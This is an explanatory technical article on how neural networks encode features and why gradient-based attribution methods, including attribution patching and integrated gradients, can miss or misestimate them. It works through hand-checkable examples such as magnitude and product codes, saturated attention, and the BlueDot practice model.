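# Which features attribution methods can detect in neural networks, and what gradient-based methods miss

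## What it means to detect a feature

Attribution methods assign credit for a neural network's output to its inputs, its intermediate values, or parts of its weights. Researchers use them to find out which properties of an input a network relies on, such as the name of a country for a text classifier or the grass behind a cow for an image classifier. Many of these methods use the gradient because one backward pass through the network yields a score for every input and intermediate value.

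An attribution method may return a score near zero for the feature "mentions a country" for any of three reasons. The network may hold no information about countries at the place examined, it may hold the information but not use it, or it may use the information in a form the method can't detect. The score is correct in the first two cases and mistaken in the third, but we can't tell from the score alone which case holds.

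### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds constants and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layer's outputs are called its activations. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate blocks of this kind with attention, which moves information between positions in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives the formula for one such block as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the list of incoming activations, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ are the constants and σ is a ReLU or a similar function.

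A layer with n activations maps each input to a point in n-dimensional space, so a layer with two activations maps it to a point in a plane. A "direction" in this space gives each activation a weight, and the input's projection onto that direction is the weighted sum of its activations.

The gradient of the output is a list of slopes, one per activation. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes and the others stay fixed. For example, a ReLU has a slope of one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. The slopes describe how the output behaves near the current activations, but changing a feature from "yes" to "no" usually moves the activations some distance.

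### Features, codes and readers

A feature is a property of the input that a network may store and use. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature formally as a function from texts to numbers whose value depends only on the text, so features exist independently of any model. Barez and colleagues instead define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to one. The input-based definition is more convenient for questions of detection because it allows for a network that stores a feature without using it, which a definition requiring causal relevance rules out.

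A feature's code is how a layer's activations represent its value. A reader is any procedure that takes activations, gradients or weights and reports whether a feature is present or used. Readers differ in which codes they can detect, and two activations, h₁ and h₂, are enough to show this. The table gives four codes for the same yes/no feature. The activations are taken before any ReLU, so they can be negative. Where a cell lists several points, they occur equally often.

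| Code | Feature present | Feature absent | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | sign of h₁ |
| Magnitude | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | size of h₁, whatever its sign |
| Product | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | sign of h₁ × h₂ |
| Angular | 0°, 120° or 240° on a circle of radius 1 | 60°, 180° or 300° | sign of h₁³ − 3h₁h₂², the cosine of three times the angle |

In the magnitude, product and angular codes, the average activation is (0, 0) whether the feature is present or absent. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, therefore ends with weights of zero and predicts 50% for every input when trained on equal numbers of both cases. A classifier that also uses squares and products of activations can separate the two cases in the magnitude and product codes, but not in the angular code. There, h₁² and h₂² average one half and h₁h₂ averages zero on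 both sets of three points, so no quadratic score can put every "present" point above every "absent" one, though a cubic score can.

The code in the product row is also a magnitude code along the diagonal, because h₁ + h₂ equals 2 or −2 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Two analysts who choose different axes can therefore describe the same network differently and both be right. A network needs only two units to read a magnitude code, since the magnitude of h₁ is ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(−h₁).

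Trained networks do contain codes of this sort. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists circular arrangements for days of the week and months of the year in two language models, and concentric rings for word position in a recurrent network. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, provides a small practice model that predicts eight yes/no features of short texts. At one layer, each feature except one has its own direction.

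Whether a code counts as linear also depends on which feature is being decoded. One example is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear classifiers on its activations distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda recalls that a classifier with one hidden layer had recovered the board well, and that the contrast looked like significant evidence against the idea that networks store features as directions. He then used a linear classifier to distinguish "mine" from "theirs", relative to the player about to move, and accuracy rose to 99%. If black is +1 and white is −1, for both the disc and the player to move, and "mine" is +1 and "theirs" is −1, then a disc's colour is its ownership multiplied by the colour of the player to move.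 The accuracies differ because the same activations encode ownership linearly but colour as this product.

### Encoded and used

A feature is encoded in a layer if it can be recovered from the layer's activations. It is used if changing it changes the network's output. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between "representation formation" and "representation use", and criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

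To test whether a layer encodes a feature, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the feature from the activations. Most probes are linear, though *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that some have one or two hidden layers. To test whether the network uses the feature, researchers intervene on the activations to change the feature's value, then rerun the rest of the network and compare outputs. In activation patching, the replacement activations come from another input, and in ablation they are usually zero. An attribution estimates the effect of such an intervention. A first-order attribution method makes this estimate from first derivatives alone, without intervening.

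A network can encode a feature without using it. For example, let h₁ be 1 when a text mentions a country and −1 when it does not, let h₂ do the same for food, and let the output be ReLU(h₂). A linear probe detects country mentions without error, but flipping h₁ does not change the output. The slope of the output with respect to h₁ is zero everywhere, which correctly indicates that the network does not use the feature. An analyst who concluded from the probe that the network uses this feature would raise a false alarm.

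If a network stores "mentions a country" in the magnitude code and outputs ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(−h₁), the output is 1 for every text that mentions a country and 0 for every other text. The feature therefore determines the output completely, but the linear probe does no better than chance. Relying on that probe produces a miss, because it fails to report a feature that the network uses.

In real language models, a probe's success is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. Elazar and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removed properties from a model's representations and measured how its behaviour changed. Probe accuracy did not correlate with how much a property mattered to the task. Their removal procedure repeatedly deletes the directions that a linear classifier relies on, so it misses features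 that such a classifier cannot find, like the one in the magnitude code above. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many components, then ablated either the components that mattered to both the probe and the model or an equal number that mattered only to the probe. Ablating the shared components flipped the model's output substantially more often.

A network can use a feature at a location where no probe can recover it. For example, if the two factors of a product code, h₁ and h₂, sit at different word positions, the activations at either position alone contain no information about the feature, so even a powerful probe will fail there. Yet flipping h₁ alone changes the feature and with it the output. A negative probe result therefore applies only to the activations the probe was given.

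### Storing features as directions and reading them by directions

Much work on language models relies on the linear representation hypothesis, usually stated as the claim that networks store features as directions. Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims that earlier writers, including Elhage and colleagues, had treated as equivalent.

*Linear representation* means that the activations are built by multiplying each feature's fixed representation vector by the feature's value and adding the results. *Linear accessibility* means that each feature's value can be read from the activations, to within a small error, by projecting them onto a probe vector for that feature. A linear code, as the table uses the term, is linear accessibility for a single feature.

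When a layer holds more features than it has activations, a condition known as superposition, it can store every feature as a direction even though no set of linear probes can recover them all. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active in any one input. Classical results on compressed sensing show that on the order of k log(m/k) activations are enough to store all the features as directions and recover them with a non-linear method. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) activations are necessary and that on the order of k² log m are enough. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the requirement in the non-linear case and nearly quadruples it in the linear case. Linear probes fail where non-linear methods can succeed when the number of activations lies between these two requirements. For yes/no features, adding a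 constant and a ReLU to each probe does not help, because a function that never decreases cannot separate values that overlap after the projection. The bounds give growth rates without constants and require recovery to work for every combination of up to k features, so they cannot be used to calculate how many features a particular model can hold.

Even where both claims are true, a feature's representation vector and its probe vector can point in different directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy", and adding numbers to their example shows how it affects attribution. Let the representation vector of "cat" be (1, 0) and that of "happy" be (1, 1), so that a text with both features has activations (2, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) recovers "cat" exactly, since it gives 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1). Now suppose the network's output is h₂, which equals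 the value of "happy". Its gradient is (0, 1). Whether the network uses "cat" depends on how the output changes when "cat" changes, which moves the activations along (1, 0). The slope in that direction is 0, correctly showing that the output doesn't depend on "cat". The slope along the probe vector is −1, which is a false alarm. Someone who trains a probe, takes its weights as "the direction of the feature" and measures the gradient along them can therefore make this mistake even with a perfect probe.

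### What a gradient method needs

For a gradient calculation to work, the slope at the chosen point multiplied by the size of the change must be close to the actual change in the output, but the code does not have to be linear.

A first-order method can correctly attribute a feature that a linear probe cannot detect. Suppose the output in the magnitude code example equals the size of h₁. At h₁ = 1 the slope is 1, so the gradient correctly predicts that setting h₁ to zero will lower the output by 1. First-order methods can also miss a feature that is linearly encoded. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a single number x raises the output along the curve 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 changes the output by about 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034. A method that multiplies slope by input therefore rates x as nearly irrelevant, even though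 a probe could read x directly.

The two examples differ in the shape of the function between the activations and the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers attributions that meet three common requirements, including that the scores add up to the change in output. It states that any such attribution equals the gradient multiplied by the input, plus a remainder bounded by the model's curvature. In a linear model, the remainder is zero.

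How a feature is encoded affects gradient methods because it determines whether the later layers must be nonlinear. No linear function of h₁ can give the same value at 1 and −1 but a different value at 0, so a network whose output tracks a magnitude-coded feature must have a nonlinearity somewhere after the layer that stores it. With a linear code, the later layers may be linear or nonlinear.

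## How gradient attribution is computed on inputs and activations

Gradient attribution follows the same procedure for a network's inputs, such as pixels or words, and its internal activations. The analyst first makes four choices, each of which restricts what the scores can show: a single number to explain, two inputs to compare (or one input and a baseline), the units to score, and a rule for combining scores over many inputs. The analyst then computes derivatives.

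*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of prompts that each name a city and leave the country blank. The model should continue with "Spain" when the city is Barcelona and "China" when it is Beijing.

### Choosing an output

The last layer of a language model outputs a score, called a logit, for each word in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Computing a gradient requires a single number, M, which for the Barcelona prompt could be the logit of "Spain", the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China", or the log-probability of "Spain". An activation that raises the logits of all country names equally gets a positive attribution score under the first option and a score of zero under the second. An analyst who uses the difference will therefore miss the parts of the network that only establish that the answer should be a country.

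Kramár and colleagues use the log-probability. They note that a logit difference is linear in the final logits, which may favour gradient estimates. They also note that it depends on which wrong answer the analyst picks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, prefers logits to probabilities because logits vary more smoothly as activations change.

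Gradient attribution is useless for some outputs, such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the unmodified run. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at a minimum on the unmodified run, where its gradient is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoid it for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The KL divergence still works with activation patching, which makes finite changes.

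### Choosing what to compare

Most of the methods below multiply a slope by the difference between two values of an activation. An activation that is the same for both inputs therefore scores zero, however much the network relies on it. Comparing the Barcelona and Beijing prompts can show where the model distinguishes Spain from China, but not whether it uses the feature "mentions a country", which has the same value in both. The two inputs must differ in the feature being tested, and preferably in little else.

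When the units are inputs, analysts often replace the second input with a baseline representing the absence of information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends a baseline that contains no signal of its own and gives an output close to zero. The paper uses a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text models. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the image being explained gets a score of zero, even if the network recognises an object by its black parts.

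With a pair of inputs, the analyst also decides which run to modify. Inserting Beijing activations into the Barcelona run ("noising") tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer, and the reverse ("denoising") tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can disagree. Suppose M is the larger of two activations, u and v, which are both 1 in the Barcelona run and both 0 in the Beijing run. Setting u to 0 in the Barcelona run leaves M at 1 because v is still 1, but setting u to 1 in the Beijing run raises M from 0 to 1.

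### Choosing units and combining scores

A unit can be a neuron, an attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention layer) or a whole layer, and analysts often score each position in the text separately. Kramár and colleagues recommend gradient methods mainly for small units, because the output tends to be closer to a linear function of a small unit than of a large one. They score each neuron after its nonlinearity instead of before. This choice doesn't change the result of activation patching, but it means the gradient estimate no longer has to approximate the nonlinearity.

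If a feature is spread over many neurons, no single neuron's score measures the feature's effect. An analyst who knows how the activations change with the feature can estimate its effect by multiplying each neuron's change in activation by the gradient at that neuron, then summing over all the neurons involved.

Analysts usually want a score for a whole task, so they average scores across prompts. If a unit scores +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, its signed mean is 0 and its mean absolute value is 2. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use the signed mean, which gives the average effect on the output but hides units like this one. Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues average absolute values, which keeps such units visible but lets estimation errors accumulate where they would otherwise cancel. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* weights each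 score by its own absolute value, so a unit that scores 4 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest gets 4 instead of the ordinary mean of 0.04. This weighting helps find rare effects but doesn't measure how rare they are.

### The formulas

Let a be the starting values of the units and b their end values. In attribution with a baseline, a is the baseline and b is the input under study. In patching, a contains the activations of the run the analyst modifies, and b contains their replacements. ∂ᵢM(a) is the slope of M with respect to unit i at a. The last two columns list the scores each method gives u and v when M = 3u − 2v.

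| Method | Score of unit i | u and v from 0 to 1 | u and v from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂ᵢM(b) | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| Gradient times input | bᵢ × ∂ᵢM(b) | 3, −2 | 15, −10 |
| Integrated gradients | (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢM(a + t(b − a)) dt | 3, −2 | 9, −6 |
| Attribution patching | (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂ᵢM(a) | 3, −2 | 9, −6 |
| Activation patching | M(a with aᵢ replaced by bᵢ) − M(a) | 3, −2 | 9, −6 |

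Activation patching is the only method in the table that intervenes. With u and v both at 0, M is 0. Setting u alone to 1 gives M = 3, and setting v alone to 1 gives M = −2. Attribution patching multiplies the slopes at the starting point, 3 and −2, by the change in each activation, which is 1. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where they are constant. All three methods give u a score of 3 and v a score of −2, which add up to 1, the change in M when both activations move.

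The methods give different results in the example that starts at 2. Gradient times input gives 15 and −10 because it measures every activation from zero, even if the analyst wanted to compare it with another value. The plain gradient ignores distance. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this the difference between local and global attribution. They illustrate it with a model of future capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are amounts invested. The second investment has the larger slope, so it earns more per unit of money. But if someone has put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the capital and the second only 100.

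For a single activation, the three difference-based methods all multiply its change by a slope. Attribution patching uses the slope at the starting point. Activation patching is equivalent to using the average slope as that activation changes alone, and integrated gradients uses the average slope as all the activations change together. These slopes are equal in a linear model but can differ in a nonlinear one, in which case attribution patching only estimates the result of activation patching.

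Some methods with different names do the same calculation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the output's value backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the incoming activations. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of it equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

### Scoring the edges between components

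Replacing a component's activation changes what every later component receives from it. Syed and colleagues score individual edges to find out which connections matter. An edge is the contribution of one component's output to the input of one later component. For example, let h = 2u and M = u + h. Raising u by 1 raises M by 3, with 1 coming through the direct edge from u to M and 2 through the edge from u to h.

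In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as input. A change in the output of one component, the sender, therefore changes the input of any later component, the receiver, by the same amount. The score of the edge between them is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the slope of M with respect to the receiver's input, summed over the coordinates. One backward pass gives the slopes for all receivers, so scoring every edge takes no further passes.

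### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that experiments alone can't settle which attribution method is best, because a strange score may come from the network, from the unnatural inputs used to test it or from the method. They propose instead that a method should satisfy certain axioms:

- **Sensitivity (a):** if the input and the baseline differ in one unit and the outputs differ, that unit gets a non-zero score.
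- **Sensitivity (b), or the dummy axiom:** if the output does not depend on a unit at all, that unit gets a score of zero.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

The gradient violates sensitivity (a). "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets no attribution. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from baseline to input, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying this average of ½ by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

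In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the analyst should use more points. A correct sum doesn't show that the method has divided the total correctly among the units.

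The axioms allow more than one way to divide the credit. Let M be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over every possible order, gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the two methods is somewhat subjective. Intervening on each input separately gives different scores again. Setting either one to zero lowers M from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1 and the total is 2. Completeness is a rule for sharing credit, so if a method satisfies it, its scores must sometimes differ from the effects of single interventions.

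The split into gradient times input plus a remainder, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves, rests on completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which the paper calls "sensitivity". The argument splits a smooth function M into a constant, a linear part and a remainder R, where the linear part uses the slopes at some chosen point c. By linearity, an attribution of M is the sum of the attributions of these pieces. The constant depends on no unit, so it contributes nothing. Each linear term depends on one unit, so the dummy axiom and completeness together give that unit the term's entire change. The score of unit i is therefore

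(bᵢ − aᵢ) × ∂ᵢM(c) + the score of unit i for R.

With a baseline of zero, the first term is gradient times input. With c at the starting point a, it is attribution patching.

The remainder can make up most of the score. In the last section's example, 1 − e^(−5x), every complete method must attribute the full change of 0.993 to x, but the slope at x = 1 accounts for only 0.034 of it. For inputs between 0 and 1, the paper's upper bound on the remainder is proportional to both the number of inputs and the largest curvature of M, so it guarantees very little for a strongly curved network with thousands of inputs.

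### What each method costs

Attribution patching needs one forward pass on each of the two inputs to record the activations, and one backward pass to compute the slopes. Those three passes score every unit, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each one. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron units for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, because they count each neuron once at every position. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes for both methods.

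Integrated gradients falls between the two in compute when the units are inputs, because each point on the path requires one gradient calculation, which covers all inputs at once. Inside the network, estimating the effect of patching each unit separately requires a separate path for each unit. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) puts the compute needed to do this for every attention head, with ten points per path, at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Many analysts therefore use attribution patching to draw up a shortlist and activation patching to check it.

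### How closely attribution patching tracks intervention

Syed and colleagues tested attribution patching on three tasks for which earlier researchers had identified by hand the circuit, the set of edges in a small language model that perform the task. The tasks were identifying who receives an object in a sentence, completing the documentation of a Python function, and completing a range of years with a later year. They ranked all the edges by mean absolute score and kept the top k. For every k, they compared the share of circuit edges kept with the share of other edges kept. They ran the same comparison for ACDC, an automated search that uses activation patching to decide which edges to remove.

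Attribution patching recovered the circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, and one version of ACDC did better on the third. But attribution patching's scores were poor estimates of the effects measured by activation patching. On the Python task, the only one where the researchers compared the two sets of scores, the R² was 0.27. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, so the measured effects were roughly half as large as estimated. When the researchers gradually moved the worst-estimated activations from one value used in patching to the other, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change.

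These findings are compatible because recovering a circuit only requires ranking its edges above the others, not estimating their effects accurately. The comparison also used circuits that people had found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. ACDC's results depend on its search procedure as well as activation patching. The result supports using attribution patching to find candidate edges, but it doesn't show that gradient scores are more accurate than interventions.

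Later studies confirm that attribution patching ranks units more accurately than it estimates the size of their effects. Kramár and colleagues ranked units in models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that attribution patching located those with the largest effects using less compute than any alternative they tried, although it badly underrated some. Zhang and Wang measured its error on the five units with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Rank correlations (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, which means that, ties aside, attribution patching put 68% to 86% of pairs of attention heads in the right order. The highest rank correlation came from a factual recall task on which the error in magnitude was 52%.

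The size of the units matters too. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two kinds of patching in eight models on a task of identifying who receives an object. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, which are much coarser units than neurons, the correlation between the two was 0.006. It rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation.

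Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily reduce the error in attribution patching. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in an illustrative test on GPT-2 that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and that a component misestimated on one prompt tended to be misestimated in the same way on others. Averaging doesn't remove such consistent errors, but their consistency makes them possible to correct.

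Attribution patching can be accurate on one model and inaccurate on a similar one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Analysts therefore have to check attribution patching against some interventions on the model they are studying, rather than rely on published figures.

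## Where a gradient reading misses a feature

A gradient of zero can mean that the output doesn't depend on an activation, or that it does but is flat at the point where the analyst computed the gradient. A nonzero gradient can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of changing an activation, if the slope changes between the activation's old value and its new one.

For a smooth output, the error of a first-order estimate equals half the curvature at some point between the original and changed inputs, multiplied by the square of the change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) derives this for masking words in a prompt. If the curvature is roughly constant, doubling the change quadruples the error.

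Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the network downstream of the patched unit. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected. An analyst therefore can't tell from a unit's activation function whether its score is reliable.

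The examples below use one or a few activations, so the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

### Flat regions

The last section's example from Sundararajan and colleagues, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a slope of 0 at x = 2, but moving x from 2 to 0 lowers F by 1. The slope is accurate for small changes, since moving x from 2 to 1.5 leaves F at 1. The error comes from applying that slope below x = 1, where F falls as x decreases.

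Starting from x = 0 instead gives a different error. The slope there is 1, so the predicted increase from moving x to 2 is 2, twice the true increase. For the same two inputs, the estimated size of the effect is therefore 0 or 2, depending on which run the analyst modifies, but the true size is 1.

Gradients can misestimate a feature's effect on a neuron that is active only when the feature is present. Let the neuron's output be M = ReLU(u), with u = 1 for texts that mention a country and u = −1 for texts that don't. On a text without a country, the slope is 0, so the estimated effect of patching in u = 1 is 0, while the true effect is 1. On a text with a country, the slope is 1, so the estimated effect of patching in u = −1 is −2, while the true effect is −1. An analyst who takes gradients only on texts without countries will miss every neuron of this kind.

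Attention also has flat regions. An attention head scores each position it can attend to by taking the dot product of that position's "key" vector and a "query" vector from the current position in the text. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two positions, the weight on the first is a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first score minus the second.

At s = 6 the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025. Moving s to 0 lowers the weight to 0.5, a change of about −0.50, but the estimate from the slope is −0.015, which is too small by a factor of more than 30. At s = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the estimated increase from moving s to 6 is 1.5. That is three times the true change, and impossible because the weight can't exceed 1.

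The sigmoid is just as flat at s = −6, where the weight is 0.0025. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight a becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/a), which is 6 for a weight of 0.0025. A patch that changes the score by that much can redirect the head's attention to a position whose key had a slope near zero. Kramár and colleagues found many pronounced misses of this type in their tests on language models, especially among keys and queries.

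Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe the same failure for edges between components. The loss can be flat at an edge's activation in the original run but change clearly as the activation moves towards its value in the other run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that edge attribution patching therefore gives a small score where the derivative is close to zero, however much the activation matters.

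An image classifier's output is often flat around the images analysts want to explain. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) brightened an image step by step from black to the full picture and recorded the logit of the predicted class. In one of their examples, the logit went from 0 to 7.2 within the first fifth of the path. They call this part the decision region and the level part after it the saturation region. The full picture is in the saturation region, so a gradient taken there measures the flat part of the path.

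In an image with thousands of pixels, a gradient map can highlight pixels even when the logit is saturated. The logit stays level along the path as long as the slopes multiplied by the pixel changes add up to about zero, so individual slopes can still be positive or negative. Walker and colleagues found that gradients from the saturation region gave noisy maps, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that plain gradients tend to highlight irrelevant parts of an image for this reason. Saturation can therefore cause false positives for some pixels as well as misses for others.

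### Symmetric points

Let M = u². Its slope is 2u, which is zero at u = 0. Moving u from 0 to either 1 or −1 raises M by 1, but the first-order estimate of the change is 0. Any move away from 0 raises M by the square of the move, which a first derivative at 0 can't detect.

An activation would rarely land exactly on such a point by chance, but one ordinary reason for it to be there is the code itself. In the magnitude code from the first section, h₁ is 0 for every text without the feature, so all of these texts lie on the symmetric point. If the output is ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(−h₁), which is the absolute value of h₁, the slope is 1 above 0 and −1 below it. The slope is undefined at 0, but standard software returns 0 there because it sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0.

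An analyst's choice of where to take the gradient can also make it miss a feature. Suppose an analyst ablates a unit by setting it to zero, then uses the gradient in the ablated network to estimate the effect of restoring it. If the unit holds a magnitude code, the estimate is zero. Setting the unit to its average activation instead gives the same estimate, because its positive and negative values average to zero.

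The output measure can also have zero slope where the gradient is taken, as the KL divergence does on the unmodified run, where it is at its minimum. Suppose a model gives two words a probability of 50% each, and ablating a component changes these to 88% and 12%. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.43, but its gradient on the unmodified run is 0 for every component. Hanna and colleagues could use the divergence with gradients because they took the gradients at blends of the two inputs, away from the minimum.

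If the problem is in the output measure, every unit in the network scores zero, which an analyst will notice. A single unit at a symmetric point is harder to spot because its score of zero looks like that of any unused unit.

### Products

Let M = uv, with both activations at 0. The slope with respect to u is v, and the slope with respect to v is u, so both are 0. Activation patching also shows no effect when only one activation is changed, because setting either u or v to 1 leaves M at 1 × 0 = 0. Setting both to 1 raises M to 1.

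For a fixed v, the product is linear in u, so the gradient's first-order estimate of the effect of changing u alone is exact. The same holds for v. Both estimates are zero here even though the network uses the pair. The table compares the effects of single changes and a joint change from different starting points.

| Start (u, v) | End (u, v) | Changing u alone | Changing v alone | Sum of the two | Changing both |
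|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

The slope estimates equal the effects of single changes in every row. In the second row, each activation is necessary for the output, so adding the two effects counts the same loss twice. The third row uses the product code from the first section, where the sign of uv gives the feature. Flipping either activation alone removes the feature, but flipping both preserves it, so the sum of the two effects is large even though flipping both has no effect.

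Products are common in transformers. For example, an attention score is the sum of the products of matching query and key coordinates. Suppose a head attends to country names through one coordinate, which is non-zero in the query when a country name is needed and non-zero in the key when the earlier word is a country name. If both values are zero in a given run, the score's slope with respect to each is zero, and patching only one of them doesn't change the score.

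A network without multiplication can behave similarly. ReLU(u + v − 1) is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1), so it equals uv when u and v are each 0 or 1.

The difficulty grows with the number of factors. Let M be the product of k activations, all at 0. Differentiating M with respect to one activation removes it from the product and leaves the others, so after differentiating with respect to fewer than k different activations, at least one remains and the derivative is 0. Differentiating twice with respect to the same activation gives 0 everywhere, because M is linear in each activation. Every derivative of order below k is therefore 0 at this point. The first nonzero derivative is the one taken once with respect to each of the k activations, which equals 1.

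A method that uses second derivatives at the origin can thus detect a product of two factors but not a product of three. Interventions have the same limit, because changing any k − 1 of the factors leaves one at 0, so M stays at 0. Only an intervention on all k at once reveals the dependence.

If exactly m of the k factors are zero at the starting point, the lowest-order nonzero derivative has order m, however large k is. For example, a product of ten activations that are all 1 or −1 has a slope of 1 or −1 with respect to each of them, so a first-order method detects all ten.

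The problem also arises when the factors are small but not zero. If four factors are each 0.1, the slope of M with respect to each one is 0.1³ = 0.001. Moving all four to 1 raises M from 0.0001 to 1, but the four first-order estimates of that increase add up to 0.0036.

The ReLU version is even harder to detect. ReLU(u₁ + … + u_k − (k − 1)) equals 1 when all k activations are 1 and 0 when their sum is at most k − 1. For k ≥ 2, it is constant in a neighbourhood of the origin, so its derivatives of every order are zero there. An analyst has to evaluate the function outside that neighbourhood to detect the dependence.

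Testing every such combination is impractical. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which make about 528 million pairs and 5.7 trillion sets of three. Zhang and Wang leave interactions between units out of their correction to attribution patching. They note that these interactions affect the measured performance of a whole circuit but not the ranking of units patched one at a time, and that the number of calculations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of units. An analyst therefore needs a hypothesis about which units belong together, such as a query and the key it is compared with, before testing them jointly.

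### Slopes that cancel in the average

A network can respond strongly to an activation on every input and still have an average slope of zero. The network in BlueDot's puzzle shows how this could happen. A pretrained language encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, which then pass through a five-layer network with ReLUs. BlueDot asked participants to find the only one of eight features that isn't linear at a particular layer, and to describe its geometry.

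That feature is "country", and the layer has 64 activations. One solver measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random text with the feature above a random text without it. A linear probe for "country" had an AUC of 0.487, no better than guessing (0.5), while a probe with one hidden layer reached 0.987. Linear probes for the other seven features had AUCs of at least 0.995.

The solver then fitted a quadratic classifier and found that it relied mostly on a single direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction for "food". Texts that mention a country have projections near zero on the food direction, and other texts lie further out on either side. The square of this projection predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. Mentions of food and of countries are independent in the data, so the network isn't exploiting a correlation between them.

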